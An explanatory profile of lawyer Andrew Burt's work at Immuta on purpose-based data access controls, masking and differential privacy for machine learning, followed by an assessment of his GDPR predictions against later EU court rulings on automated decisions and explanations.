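# Andrew Burt at Immuta: data governance and access controls for machine learning

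## Who is Andrew Burt, and what problem did Immuta set out to solve?

Andrew Burt is a US lawyer who works on the legal risks of data and artificial intelligence. From 2016 he spent about six years at Immuta, a company that sells data governance software, or tools for deciding who inside an organisation may see which data, in what form and for what reason. Much of his work there concerned machine learning, in which programmers build a model from examples instead of writing its instructions themselves. Such models need a lot of data, often about people, and the law limits what organisations may do with personal data. Burt's job was to turn those limits into rules that software could apply.

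### From the FBI to Immuta

Burt is a former reporter for U.S. News & World Report, according to the author's note to *American Hysteria*, his May 2015 history of political extremism in the United States. He received a law degree from Yale in 2014, according to *Andrew Burt*, a biography from ZwillGen, the law firm he now advises. After law school he joined the FBI's Cyber Division as special adviser for policy to its head. He was also the division's chief compliance and privacy officer, according to the biographical note in InfoQ's *Q&A with Immuta on the Implications of EU's General Data Protection Regulation*, and the lead author of the bureau's internal review of the 2014 attack on Sony, in which hackers stole and published employee records, emails and unreleased films.

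The idea behind his later work came from the FBI job. Data from serious intrusions came with legal conditions, which lawyers explained in memos, one question at a time. "We were just getting crushed," Burt told Ciara Byrne, who profiled him as one of a new breed of technical lawyers. He began to wonder whether a lawyer could write something for a computer to execute instead of a memo for a colleague to read. So he taught himself Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them. Many data regulations can be expressed roughly this way, as rules that allow or deny access depending on the kind of record and the kind of user.

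In his first-week post for Immuta's blog, *A Lawyer and A Data Scientist Walk Into A Bar*, Burt wrote that the coming European data law was 19 months away. That law took effect in May 2018, so he must have started around October 2016. His title was chief privacy officer and legal engineer, and he still held it in early 2019, when he discussed machine learning and security on O'Reilly's Data Show podcast. By the spring of 2020 he was chief legal officer, according to Global Legal Post's *Immuta chief legal officer co-launches Washington DC-based AI legal boutique*, which covered the law firm he was starting alongside his Immuta job. ZwillGen says he spent six years at the company, which would mean he left in about 2022.

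### A company out of military intelligence

Immuta's founders had run into the same problem from the technical side. Matthew Carroll, its chief executive, served as a US Army intelligence officer in Iraq and later ran data programmes for the intelligence agencies at the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation. He left to start Immuta with Steve Touw and Michael Schiller, as he recounts in Okta's *Founders in Focus* (2021). Intelligence analysts have different levels of clearance, so one person on a project may be barred from a table that a colleague can see. Carroll told Proffitt (2019), in *No Black Box*, that people managed this by hand when he first worked on the problem.

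Sources disagree on when the company began. Immuta (2017) gave 2014 when it announced an early funding round, and SiliconANGLE's *Making lawyers happy* (2019) repeats that year. Carroll has said 2015, and Immuta now dates its work "since 2015". The best evidence is *Client Spotlight* (2016) from WilmerHale, whose lawyers did the paperwork. It puts the company's formation ten months before its first financing in July 2015, or about September 2014. The 2015 date probably marks that financing or the start of trading.

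In mid-2016 Immuta had eight clients. WilmerHale's list includes a transport manufacturer handling data from robots that look for defects in railway systems, a French telecoms company preparing for the European law, and a drug company that wanted to use data from Germany, France and the United States together without breaking any of their rules. The US and British governments were also customers. Around 2018, when Immuta raised $20 million, Carroll told Technical.ly that the federal government was still the largest client and that about half of the 34 staff had come from intelligence or other government agencies. Banks, including Barclays, were the next market.

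Some customers were training models directly. The children's health company Cognoa wanted to predict where a child falls on the autism spectrum, and Carroll said Immuta's role was to anonymise the records used in the work.

Immuta raised another $100 million in June 2022 at a valuation of $1 billion, as BigDATAwire's *Immuta Raises $100M Series E as the Latest Data Access Unicorn* (2022) reported. The investors included the venture arm of Snowflake, a cloud data company. In 2026 Immuta extended its product to AI agents, programs that request data and act on it with little human direction.

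### What a model needs and what the law allows

The problem that Immuta set out to solve needs a little background on models and a little on European law.

A programmer builds a model from examples, called training data. For a model that recognises broken bones, for instance, the programmer collects a large number of X-rays that doctors have already labelled "fracture" or "no fracture". A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers on those examples mostly match the labels. A hospital can then give the finished model a new X-ray, and the model returns a prediction. Both training and use can involve personal information. The people may be different at each stage, and the patients whose X-rays were used for training may never find out that the model exists.

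A model's behavior depends largely on the data chosen to train it. Andrew Gilman, then Immuta's chief customer officer, pointed out in SiliconANGLE's *Software-enforced data policies ensure GDPR-compliant algorithms* (2017) that most firms take fairly simple algorithms from free public libraries, so the data and its preparation make the difference. This makes privacy rules awkward for data scientists in a way they aren't for people reading a report, since removing a column or blurring some values may change the resulting model.

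The European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016. It covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. A name qualifies, and so can an internet address or a few details that together identify someone. Three of its requirements matter most here.

- **A legal basis.** An organisation needs one of six grounds for handling personal data at all. Consent is the best known. The others are a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and the organisation's own legitimate interests where the person's rights do not outweigh them. InfoQ's introduction to its interview with Burt and Touw has explicit consent as a general requirement, which overstates the rule.
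- **Purpose limitation.** The organisation must specify why it is collecting the data, and may not go on to use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. Some new uses pass. The test looks at how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, what kind of data is involved, what might happen to the person, and what safeguards are in place.
- **Fines.** For breaches of the basic principles the ceiling is 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

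Purpose limitation is the requirement that constrains machine learning. Touw told InfoQ that a firm typically collects data for one reason and later finds that the "exhaust" from that activity is worth money for something else. For example, a shop that collected phone numbers to arrange deliveries may want to use them in a model that predicts which customers will spend more. Nothing technical prevents this, but before training the model, the shop must determine whether the law allows the new use.

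Europe's 1995 Data Protection Directive already had rules on purposes and legal grounds, and Burt told InfoQ that it and the GDPR take a very similar approach to privacy, but the fines had changed. He calculated that Apple, whose revenue was then above $200 billion a year, could be fined $8 billion, while US privacy fines often ran from hundreds of thousands of dollars to a few million. His figure is a maximum, and regulators set actual fines case by case.

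### Why approval by hand breaks down

Carroll and Burt gave their fullest account of the problem in *Data management, regulation, the future of AI*, a 2018 episode of the podcast Practical AI. Their account begins with how data scientists work. An ordinary business analyst uses a reporting tool built around the questions its designers expected, but a data scientist doesn't know in advance which data will be useful and so wants to run unplanned queries on many databases. In a large firm, those databases belong to different departments, each with its own login. Carroll described teams managing hundreds of access keys.

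Even when the technical connection works, legal limits still apply. "Data has rules attached to it," Burt told Byrne, and the rules vary with where the data came from and what it describes. His first-week post gives the example of a company that wants to predict the behavior of its customers in Germany, Switzerland, the United States and Canada. Each country has its own regulations, so one table may contain rows under four legal regimes. Joining two harmless tables can also create a sensitive one, and Carroll advised asking for a new legal review whenever a project combines sources.

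Three parties then have to agree. The department that owns the data fears blame if something goes wrong, the data scientist wants as much relevant data as possible, and the lawyers want to limit its use. They hold meetings, a lawyer writes a memo, the IT department interprets it, and somebody updates the permissions in each database. If the project's aim changes a month later, the permissions may no longer be right.

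The difficulty is mostly the number of combinations a lawyer would have to rule on. If a firm has 200 datasets and 30 teams, and each team works on three kinds of project, there are 18,000 combinations of data, team and purpose. At ten minutes each, deciding them all would take a lawyer 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. Most will never come up, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will, and a change in the law can reopen those already decided.

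The obvious shortcut is to give each team its own copy of the data. For example, the owner prepares one version of a table with names removed for the marketing team and another with only German customers for a different team. Each copy then has to be maintained and protected, and when a customer asks the firm to erase a record, someone has to find every copy of it. Data scientists also make their own copies, downloading whatever they can reach so they can work faster, and Carroll warned that they might be breaking the rules. Immuta instead left the data where it was and put a layer of software between the data and its users to apply the rules as each query runs.

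Carroll has given two figures for the scale of the problem. He told Proffitt that permission locks kept one financial customer's own data scientists from 70 percent of its data, and he told SiliconANGLE that a single query in a large enterprise might on average have to satisfy more than 500,000 policies. The first figure is believable for a bank, though it describes one unnamed firm. The second means little without knowing what he counted as a policy. Immuta's own estimates of the delay vary, from "month-long processes" in the release announcing Burt's appointment to hours or days in CRN's *Immuta Launches Data Provisioning System For AI Agents*.

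### Lawyers who write rules for machines

Software can only enforce precisely stated rules, so lawyers on Burt's team turned legal requirements into rules that Immuta's software could enforce. Immuta called this legal engineering. When Byrne spoke to him, Burt was sketching a questionnaire on HIPAA, the US law on health records, that would use a customer's answers to generate the matching data rules. In a post on Immuta's blog from about late 2017, he wrote that the team's next jobs included breaking the GDPR down into logical steps a machine could execute and seeing how far its requirements overlapped with data laws in China and Turkey. He also wanted to build in parts of the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk management, the banking practice of documenting, independently checking and monitoring models that affect decisions.

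The team was small when Immuta announced the arrival of Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, a GDPR specialist; its other legal engineers were Burt and Daniel Wu. Burt's biography on a recent podcast from Red Clover Advisors, a privacy consultancy, credits him with the world's first legal engineering team focused on automating data governance. That may be true, but the idea is older, and Burt has traced it to a 1989 article by a group of lawyers at Stanford.

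An old doubt about such projects is that much of the law does not reduce to logic. A computer can look up whether a user works in Germany, but whether a new purpose for using data is compatible with the original one is a judgement on which competent lawyers may differ. Burt accepted this, telling InfoQ that some questions, such as whether data is anonymous enough for a second use, are grey areas that can need a human decision, which technology can then enforce and record. On that view, the software saves the lawyer from answering the same question hundreds of times but does not make the first answer right.

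### Weighing a seller's argument

Burt argued for controlling data by purpose while he was an officer of a company that sold tools for doing so. Immuta's sales stood to benefit if the GDPR looked frightening and memos and meetings looked hopeless. The argument also often appeared in venues with ties to Immuta. The company sponsored the 2017 SiliconANGLE interview, though the outlet disclosed this and said sponsors had no editorial control. Okta was an investor, and WilmerHale was the company's law firm. Even the outside surveys Burt cited to InfoQ to show how unready firms were for the GDPR came from Dell and Symantec, which had security products to sell. Dell's venture arm later invested in Immuta.

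None of this makes the argument wrong. Burt's statements about what a law requires are easy to check against the text and against what regulators and courts did afterwards. Claims about conditions inside companies are harder to check because they mostly rest on what Carroll says his customers told him, so they count as informed testimony from an interested party. The claim that Immuta's product fixes the problem needs the most evidence, and customer stories told by the vendor are weak evidence for it.

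Some of Burt and Carroll's advice did not help sell Immuta's product, which makes it easier to trust. When the host of Practical AI asked for practical first steps, Burt recommended writing down at the start what a project should achieve and what it must avoid, and keeping records good enough for a newcomer to take over. Carroll told data scientists to talk to their lawyers early and to stop collecting data they had no use for. He said a model that detects broken bones probably doesn't need the soft tissue in the image.

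## How does Immuta's software limit what data is used for?

Burt came to think that the law should put less weight on what data organisations collect and more on what they do with it. He made the case with Daniel Geer, a computer security specialist, in *Flat Light*, a 2018 essay for the Hoover Institution. They start from the way facts about a person combine. A shopping receipt reveals little, but they cite the well-known story that the retailer Target inferred a teenager's pregnancy from her purchases before her family knew. Each added dataset multiplies the possible inferences. Data scientists can't tell what a model will find before they train it, so a customer who ticks a consent box can't know what she is giving away.

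For that reason, Burt and Geer expected privacy rules based on consent to fail overall. They thought limits on collection were failing too, because nobody can take part in modern life without producing data. They wrote that such limits still had some use but were becoming "more useless every day". They wanted laws that make an organisation justify its use of each dataset, and that restrict the permitted reasons for as long as it holds the data.

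Legal scholars have largely supported the argument about consent. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) describes how companies ask for fresh consent when a new use is incompatible with the original purpose, which consumer groups criticise as a way around the rule. The argument about collection is weaker. A firm can't leak or misuse data it never gathered, and the official who approves a use can't foresee everything the data will reveal either, though she at least knows what the project is. Limits on use also have a drawback. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) notes that reusing data in new contexts has contributed to progress in machine learning, and argues that the usual wording of purposes hinders worthwhile reuse.

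Burt and Geer had another reason to follow data through its whole life, which applies particularly to models. A programmer can read an ordinary program's source code to find out why it rejected a loan. To explain a model's decision, she has to look at its training data because, as Burt and Geer wrote, "we do not have source code, we have source data". If somebody has corrupted that data, the model may go wrong in ways that don't show in its code. Burt and Geer therefore treated data provenance, the record of where data came from, who handled it and how they changed it, as a core part of keeping data trustworthy.

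Immuta's software ties purposes to data. According to *The Seven Sins of Personal-Data Processing Systems under GDPR* (2019), software designers usually give purposes to programs and models instead, and treat data as a resource that any of them may use.

### From a purpose to a query

Suppose a bank wants customers' names to be visible only for fraud work. In Immuta's current product, as Immuta's *Getting Started* guide and Immuta's *Projects and Purposes* describe it, the process goes like this:

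1. A governor, the person in charge of the rules, creates a purpose called "fraud detection". It comes with an acknowledgement, a statement that users must accept before working under it.
2. The governor or the table's owner writes a rule that masks names for everyone except users acting under that purpose.
3. An analyst creates a project, which is a set of people and tables, and adds the customer table and the fraud purpose to it.
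4. A manager approves the purpose for that project. Until then the project does nothing.
5. Each member accepts the acknowledgement. Immuta keeps the text, the time and the purpose. Anyone who refuses can't join.
6. The analyst switches to the project and runs a query. The software treats the query as fraud work and returns the names.

While the analyst is in the project, she sees only that project's tables. The log then records why someone used a table as well as who used it. According to Immuta's *Why Use Purposes?*, the manager sees the list of tables, members and documentation before deciding, and must approve again if the members or tables change. A governor can also write a stricter rule that hides the whole table unless the user is acting under a named purpose. On Snowflake, Immuta does this by filtering out every row.

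What the software allows depends largely on how the governor defines the purposes. Governors can nest one purpose inside another. In Immuta's example, a rule limits health data to "Research", which contains Marketing, Product and Onboarding, so anyone working under Research.Marketing satisfies the rule. The software is designed to allow this, though it might surprise a patient who agreed to research.

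### Roles, attributes and purposes

Most organisations use role-based access control, in which an administrator gives permissions to a role such as "claims handler" and assigns people to it. This works well as long as each job needs a fixed set of data. Touw told InfoQ that matching database roles to every possible purpose would be "an implementation nightmare". Immuta now says that 100 users and ten kinds of task could require 1,000 roles, though that is a worst case because roles are meant to be shared.

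Attribute-based access control uses rules that compare facts about the user, the data and the situation. In an example from Immuta's *Data Policy Types Reference Guide*, an insurer shows employees only the claims from the state where their office is, so an employee in Missouri sees only the Missouri rows. One rule covers every state and still works when new employees join.

Purpose-based access control is meant to account for a person's current task, which can change while their job and office stay the same. In Immuta's example, Morgan may see staff satisfaction surveys because Morgan is studying why employees leave, not because Morgan works in human resources. Touw described an analyst who sees identifiable records in the morning and, after switching tasks, an anonymised version in the afternoon through the same connection. In Immuta's rules, a governor can combine the current purpose with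 conditions on the user's groups and attributes.

### One analyst, two views of a bank table

Here is an invented table of six bank customers. An analyst working in the fraud project asks for every column and gets this:

| Customer | Age | Town | Missed a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| R. Okafor | 30–39 | Leeds | No |
| S. Lindqvist | 30–39 | Leeds | Yes |
| T. Brennan | 60–69 | York | No |
| U. Castellano | 60–69 | York | No |
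| V. Marsh | 60–69 | Leeds | Yes |
| W. Adeyemi | 20–29 | York | No |

After lunch she switches to a project that is building a marketing model, and runs the same query. The governor has written three masking rules with an exception for fraud work, and the exception no longer covers her:

| Customer | Age | Town | Missed a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7c1e… | 30–39 | Leeds | No |
| b940… | 30–39 | Leeds | Yes |
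| 03fa… | 60–69 | York | No |
| e6d2… | 60–69 | York | Yes |
| 51b8… | blank | blank | Yes |
| a97f… | blank | blank | No |

The first rule hashes the names, replacing each one with a string of characters that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. The same name always produces the same string within a table, so the analyst can still count how often a customer appears. Immuta makes the strings differ between tables to stop users from joining two masked tables on the hashed column, though a project can allow such joins.

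Hashing alone would not protect Marsh, the only customer in the table who is in their sixties and lives in Leeds. Anyone who knew these two facts could find Marsh's row without the name. Immuta's *Availability of Data* gives the example of a staff table with only one Tongan man, whose salary a colleague could look up by searching for his race and gender.

The second rule therefore applies k-anonymity with k = 2 to age and town, so each row must share its combination of the two with at least one other row. The first four rows already do. Marsh's and Adeyemi's combinations are unique, so the software blanks both values in both rows, which makes the two rows match on those columns. The governor has to cover both columns in a single rule. With a separate rule for each column, Leeds, York and "60–69" would all pass because each appears three times, and Marsh's row would show both values and still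 be unique.

k-anonymity has a well-known gap. Brennan and Castellano share an age band and a town, and neither has missed a payment. With only the first two rules in place, a neighbour who knew that Brennan was in the table would learn that she pays on time without having to work out which row is hers. Immuta's guide gives a worse case, in which five male welders share a postcode and all report substance abuse.

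The third rule uses randomized response to deal with this. For each customer, the software reports the true yes or no with probability 0.75 and the opposite with probability 0.25. In the marketing view, Castellano's "No" has become "Yes", and the analyst can't tell which answers have changed.

The protection is measurable. A customer who missed a payment shows up as "Yes" with probability 0.75, and a customer who did not shows up as "Yes" with probability 0.25, so a "Yes" is three times as likely in the first case. Differential privacy expresses its limit as a number, ε (epsilon), which is the natural logarithm of the largest such ratio. Here

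ε = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

If the neighbour thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance Brennan had missed a payment (odds of 1 to 9), seeing a "Yes" could raise that to at most 25 percent (odds of 3 to 9). A smaller ε would protect Brennan more but require more false answers.

The analyst can still estimate the totals because they know the error rate. If a share *p* of customers really missed a payment, the expected share of "Yes" answers is 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*), or 0.25 + 0.5*p*. If 3,000 out of 10,000 customers show "Yes", then *p* is about 10 percent, give or take about a percentage point. With six customers, the estimate would be useless. The marketing model also becomes less accurate, since about a quarter of the payment answers in its training data are wrong.

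Immuta derives the randomness from fixed properties of the table and the row, so the analyst shouldn't be able to average the noise away by repeating the query, as they could if the software drew new random answers each time. The limit covers only one noisy answer per person. If a second column recorded the same fact with its own noise, the two together could shift the odds by a factor of nine. The limit also doesn't settle whether the marketing view is legally anonymous.

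### People with different permissions on one project

Masking gets harder when colleagues share their work. Immuta gives the example of Sally, who is allowed to see personal details and card numbers, and Bob, who is allowed to see only the card numbers. If they work together, Sally could easily put personal details into a file she shares with Bob.

Project equalization gives Sally and Bob the same view of the data. The software compares the members' permissions on the project's tables and keeps only those they share, so Sally can't see the personal details while she works in the project. The two can then save their results in a workspace, an area of the database that only project members can read or write. The shared view also prevents two data scientists on the project from unknowingly training the same model on different versions of the data.

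### Twenty years of purpose-based databases

Database researchers had worked out most of these ideas long before Immuta existed. In *Hippocratic Databases*, published sixteen years before *Flat Light*, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002) designed a system at IBM that attaches purposes to personal records and requires each query to include its purpose. Their bookseller example applies purpose limitation to training data. An online bookseller has a customer, Bob, who is happy for the shop to use his purchases for recommendations, and another, Alice, who is not. A query that gathers purchases to build a recommendation model is labelled "recommendations", so it returns Bob's purchases but not Alice's.

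In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (2004), Byun, Bertino and Li arranged purposes in a tree and had users add a phrase such as "FOR marketing" to their queries. A privacy officer could list both allowed and forbidden purposes, and prohibitions always overrode permissions. For example, an officer could allow health data to be used for research but forbid the marketing branch of research. The database would then also refuse a query labelled just "research", because that might include marketing, and the user would have to name a narrower purpose.

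The IBM design followed the choices of individual customers, whereas Immuta's process begins with purposes that a governor sets for the organisation. A governor could still write a row rule that leaves out people who have refused a particular use. Immuta's contribution was mainly to sell the idea as a product that works across many kinds of database, with approvals and records built in.

### From Burt's time to AI agents

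The core of the mechanism dates from Burt's years at the company. He described purpose restrictions in the InfoQ interview. In a product sheet dated November 2018, Immuta lists them along with masking, audit records and differential privacy. It also promises "mathematical guarantees that no PII can be accessed or discovered", where PII means personally identifiable information. That is an overstatement, because differential privacy limits what an observer can learn but does not eliminate it. *Automated Data Governance 101* (2019), an Immuta white paper, explains that users "must declare the project" they are working on and that the software applies the rules to each query as it runs.

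k-anonymity was in the product by version 2022.5, as Immuta's *Policy Adjustments* page shows, which is about when Burt left. The guides that cover randomized response and equalization seem to be somewhat later, though Immuta may have offered both features earlier. The company has also moved the point of enforcement. In 2019 its software stood between users and the data, and it now sets rules directly inside platforms such as Snowflake and Databricks.

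The newest data users are AI agents. Carroll (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Data Access*, argued that an agent should not log in as the employee who asked the question, because the records would then not show which of them had read the data. Immuta's new feature, still a preview that customers must request, gives the agent its own identity. When an employee asks the agent something, Immuta creates a temporary database role for that session, which adds the employee's permissions to the agent's. Immuta's *Agentic Data Access Reference Guide* gives the example of Taylor, a finance analyst who can see revenue figures but not the table of sales regions. The agent has access to that table, so it can break the revenue down by region for Taylor, but only for the finance department's rows.

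Purpose is less developed here than in the older project system. Carroll wrote that every action is traceable to a human, an agent, a purpose and the data. The sample request in the guide includes the agent's credentials, the employee's username, the data platforms and an expiry time, but has no field for a purpose. Immuta claims on its product page that it works out the overlap between the human's authority, the agent's capabilities and the task's purpose, but also says there that customers will be able to define a task's intent "soon".

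For now, Immuta recommends a separate agent for each repeatable business purpose, such as customer support or financial forecasting. This is close to role-based control, with the agent as the role. According to Immuta's *Introduction* to the feature, agents that run scheduled jobs, including model training, keep standing access instead of receiving a temporary role. A bank that wants to limit what such an agent trains on has to do so when it sets the agent's permissions. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, a commentary from outside the company, Webber sees purpose and data minimisation as the guardrails that agents particularly need.

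### Where the control stops

The software doesn't verify why anyone runs a query. An analyst in the fraud project can look up a former partner, and the database will treat the query as fraud work. Byun and colleagues wrote in 2004 that relying on users to state their purpose "requires complete trust on the users". Immuta's approval step limits who can claim a purpose and for which tables, but it doesn't check individual queries.

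Researchers have suggested further checks. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, checked the stated purpose against the user's role and conditions such as the time of day. A firm can also tie a purpose to an application that performs only one task. Agrawal and colleagues proposed comparing each query with past ones. If customer service staff normally look at fewer than 1,000 records a day, the system should flag an employee who asks for every customer's email address. These checks work best for routine jobs and are harder to apply to data scientists, whose work involves unusual queries.

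Audit logs help after the fact if somebody reads them. A reviewer can see from a log that an analyst opened her neighbour's record under the fraud purpose, and the signed acknowledgement makes it hard for her to plead ignorance. In a submission to the White House science office, Immuta (2022) classed access controls, monitoring and auditing as "soft" protections, which often assume that whoever handles the data is trustworthy. It contrasted them with methods that rest on mathematics, such as differential privacy.

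The check also ends when data leaves the system, so no rule applies to a copy of the fraud view that an analyst has downloaded to a laptop. Members-only workspaces reduce the need for downloads, but Immuta warned in its 2023.2 documentation that they did not work with a Snowflake setting that Immuta now turns on by default, so a customer would need to check whether the two are compatible. Masking still protects names after a download, since the copy of the marketing view doesn't contain them.

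It is harder still to limit what a trained model is used for. Suppose the bank trains a fraud model on the full customer table, under an approved purpose. The marketing team then borrows the model and uses its scores to decide who gets a loan offer. The team never queries the training data, so the masking rules on that data don't apply. The rules do apply when the team fetches customer records to feed into the model, but the columns it is allowed to see may be enough to run it. Immuta's 2022 submission discusses what people who receive a model from someone else could infer about individuals in the data, a risk that researchers had already demonstrated by attacking models. It doesn't address whether those people may use the model for a new purpose.

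The bank could store the model's scores in a separate table and put a purpose rule on that table, which would work until someone copied the model. Otherwise the bank has to rely on records. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, requires firms that rely on consent for a specific purpose to document that the model uses the data only as authorised. Immuta's logs can supply part of this documentation because they link tables to projects and purposes, but someone at the bank still has to record which project produced which model.

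## What did Burt say privacy law requires of machine learning, and was it right?

*How will the GDPR impact machine learning?* (Burt, 2018) appeared nine days before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 and answered the three questions Burt heard most often at Immuta. He wrote that machine learning would stay legal in Europe but carry a heavy compliance burden. He thought people affected by a model would probably be owed some basic information about it, and that companies would rarely have to retrain a model because someone had withdrawn consent. This was roughly Immuta's position too. In a comment on O'Reilly's conference site, Touw recommended the article as a good summary of the slides from his talk.

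Judges and regulators have since dealt with parts of all three questions. Burt was right that the law would not ban machine learning. He underestimated how much explanation the law would require, and his view on retraining relied on a technical assumption that no longer holds for every kind of model.

### Is machine learning banned?

The worry about a ban came from Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An online lender makes such a decision when it turns down an applicant without any employee looking at the form. The law allows these decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when another law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented.

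Lawyers disagreed about whether this was only a right to object or a ban. A right to object would let the lender carry on until an applicant complained, while a ban would require the lender to fit one of the exceptions before switching the system on. The Working Party 29, an official EU group that interpreted privacy law, read it as a ban. Burt said he was one of many lawyers who objected to that reading, but he based his answer on it and expected the exceptions to let most projects go ahead.

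That was sound advice, because the Court of Justice of the EU took the stricter view in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after SCHUFA reported negatively on her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

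The judges held that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it. They also held that calculating the score is itself the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the result. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was low. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could decline to explain the score on the grounds that the bank had made the decision, while the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

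The SCHUFA ruling goes further than Burt expected. He told data scientists to ask whether a human was directly involved in the decision. Under the ruling, Article 22 still applies to the scoring company even if a bank employee signs every refusal, as long as the employee nearly always follows the score. Scoring can still be lawful under one of the exceptions. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the judges left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

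Burt also made the ban sound broader than it is. He wrote that a huge number of models would run without a human in the loop and that such use was "likely prohibited by default". But the ban applies only if the decision also has a serious effect on someone, a condition he had stated earlier in the article and left out here. A model that picks which newsletter a customer receives would rarely have such an effect.

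Burt thought companies would often use the exception for explicit consent, and he described the careful tracking of consents and withdrawals this would require. In *Flat Light*, he and Geer expected rules based on consent to fail, but the two predictions are compatible, since companies may well rely on consent even if it protects people badly. A company that has a person's consent must still let her give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

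Article 22 is about decisions, so training a model raises a separate legal question. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, accepts in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a company may be able to train on personal data without consent, on the basis of its legitimate interests. The company has to name a lawful, specific and real interest, such as building a chatbot to help users. It has to show that it needs the data and that no less intrusive method would reach its goal. Its interests must also not be outweighed by those of the people in the data, and what those people could reasonably have expected counts in the weighing.

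The middle step gives masking some legal value. If a bank could build an equally good model from a table without names, it would struggle to show that it needed the names.

### What does a company have to explain?

Before the GDPR took effect, scholars argued over whether it contained a "right to explanation". Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, thought that it might in effect create one. Others denied this, and Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the right existed "whether one uses the phrase or not" (quoted in KDnuggets' *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?*, 2018).

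The dispute was about the law's wording. Articles 13 to 15, which are binding, entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the non-binding commentary that accompanies the law.

Burt took a middle position in a 2017 article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He thought describing a model's logic and explaining one decision were less different than they seemed, but that the law required only the description. Because people had a right to object to automated decisions, he argued, companies had to tell them enough to opt out intelligently.

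Burt therefore advised privacy officers to find out what type of model their company uses, what data went into it, and what happens to people when it produces a false positive or a false negative. They could then write a general explanation focused on the choice a person faces. In the 2018 article, he reduced the duty to "some basic form of information about what is occurring" and thought it implausible that regulators would demand a full account of a model's inner workings.

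The Court of Justice of the EU had to decide what the phrase required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit.

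The judges held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced for her. Even if the model is complex, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how.

Burt was right that this would not require disclosing the whole model. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over its formula, CK's value on each factor and a list of scores from the months before and after hers. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested telling the person how far a change in her data would have changed the outcome. For example, a company might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her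 address for three years instead of one.

That kind of answer avoids much of the difficulty Burt described in 2017, when he wrote that the only thing harder than training good models was explaining them, because the company can change one input and run the model again without tracing what happened inside it. The answer is partial, since any of several changes might have altered the result, but the applicant can check it against her own circumstances.

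Burt linked the information to opting out and missed its main purpose. The judges linked it to contesting a decision already made, which a person can't do without knowing the reasons. They used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, so a recital Burt had treated as optional now affects how the binding rule is read. A general explanation of the kind he recommended would not have told CK why she couldn't get a phone contract despite a good score on paper.

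Neither of Burt's articles deals with trade secrets, which both credit companies relied on. The court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the material to a regulator or judge, who then decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### What happens to a model when someone withdraws consent?

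Burt called retraining perhaps one of the most difficult of these questions. Suppose a customer lets her bank train a model on her records, then withdraws her consent a year later. Does the bank have to retrain the model without her records?

Burt thought a customer who withdrew her consent could almost never force a bank to retrain its model. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so the bank may keep what that processing produced, including the model. The bank can also normally delete the training data without changing how the finished model works. The customer could force a retraining only if the model were still using her data in some sense, for instance if someone could recover her records from it. Burt knew of research by Nicolas Papernot and others showing that this could happen. He judged it "pretty unlikely" in practice because, as far as he knew, only academics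 had done it, in conditions far removed from ordinary business.

How well that holds depends on the model. A simple credit formula with 20 inputs consists of about 21 numbers, even if the bank trained it on 100,000 customers, and so few numbers can't contain all of those customers' records. A support vector machine, one of the model types Burt mentioned in his IAPP article, often keeps some of its training examples in the finished model. Those copies remain even if the bank deletes the original table.

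Language models, which learn to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text, can store much more of their training data. Researchers have since given them the start of a passage and got back long stretches of training text almost word for word, including most of some popular novels. The risk to any one private person is usually much lower, because their details may appear only once in the training data, while famous books tend to appear many times. Still, Burt was reasoning about models inside companies, and his reassurance doesn't apply to a chatbot that anyone can question.

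Under the EDPB's legal test, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if someone is very unlikely to be able to extract the data from the model directly, and the model is also very unlikely to reveal it in answers to queries, whether or not anyone is trying to get it. Regulators judge this case by case from the company's own documentation, which may include evidence that the model resists attacks. So a company has to be able to show that recovery is unlikely, which Burt only assumed.

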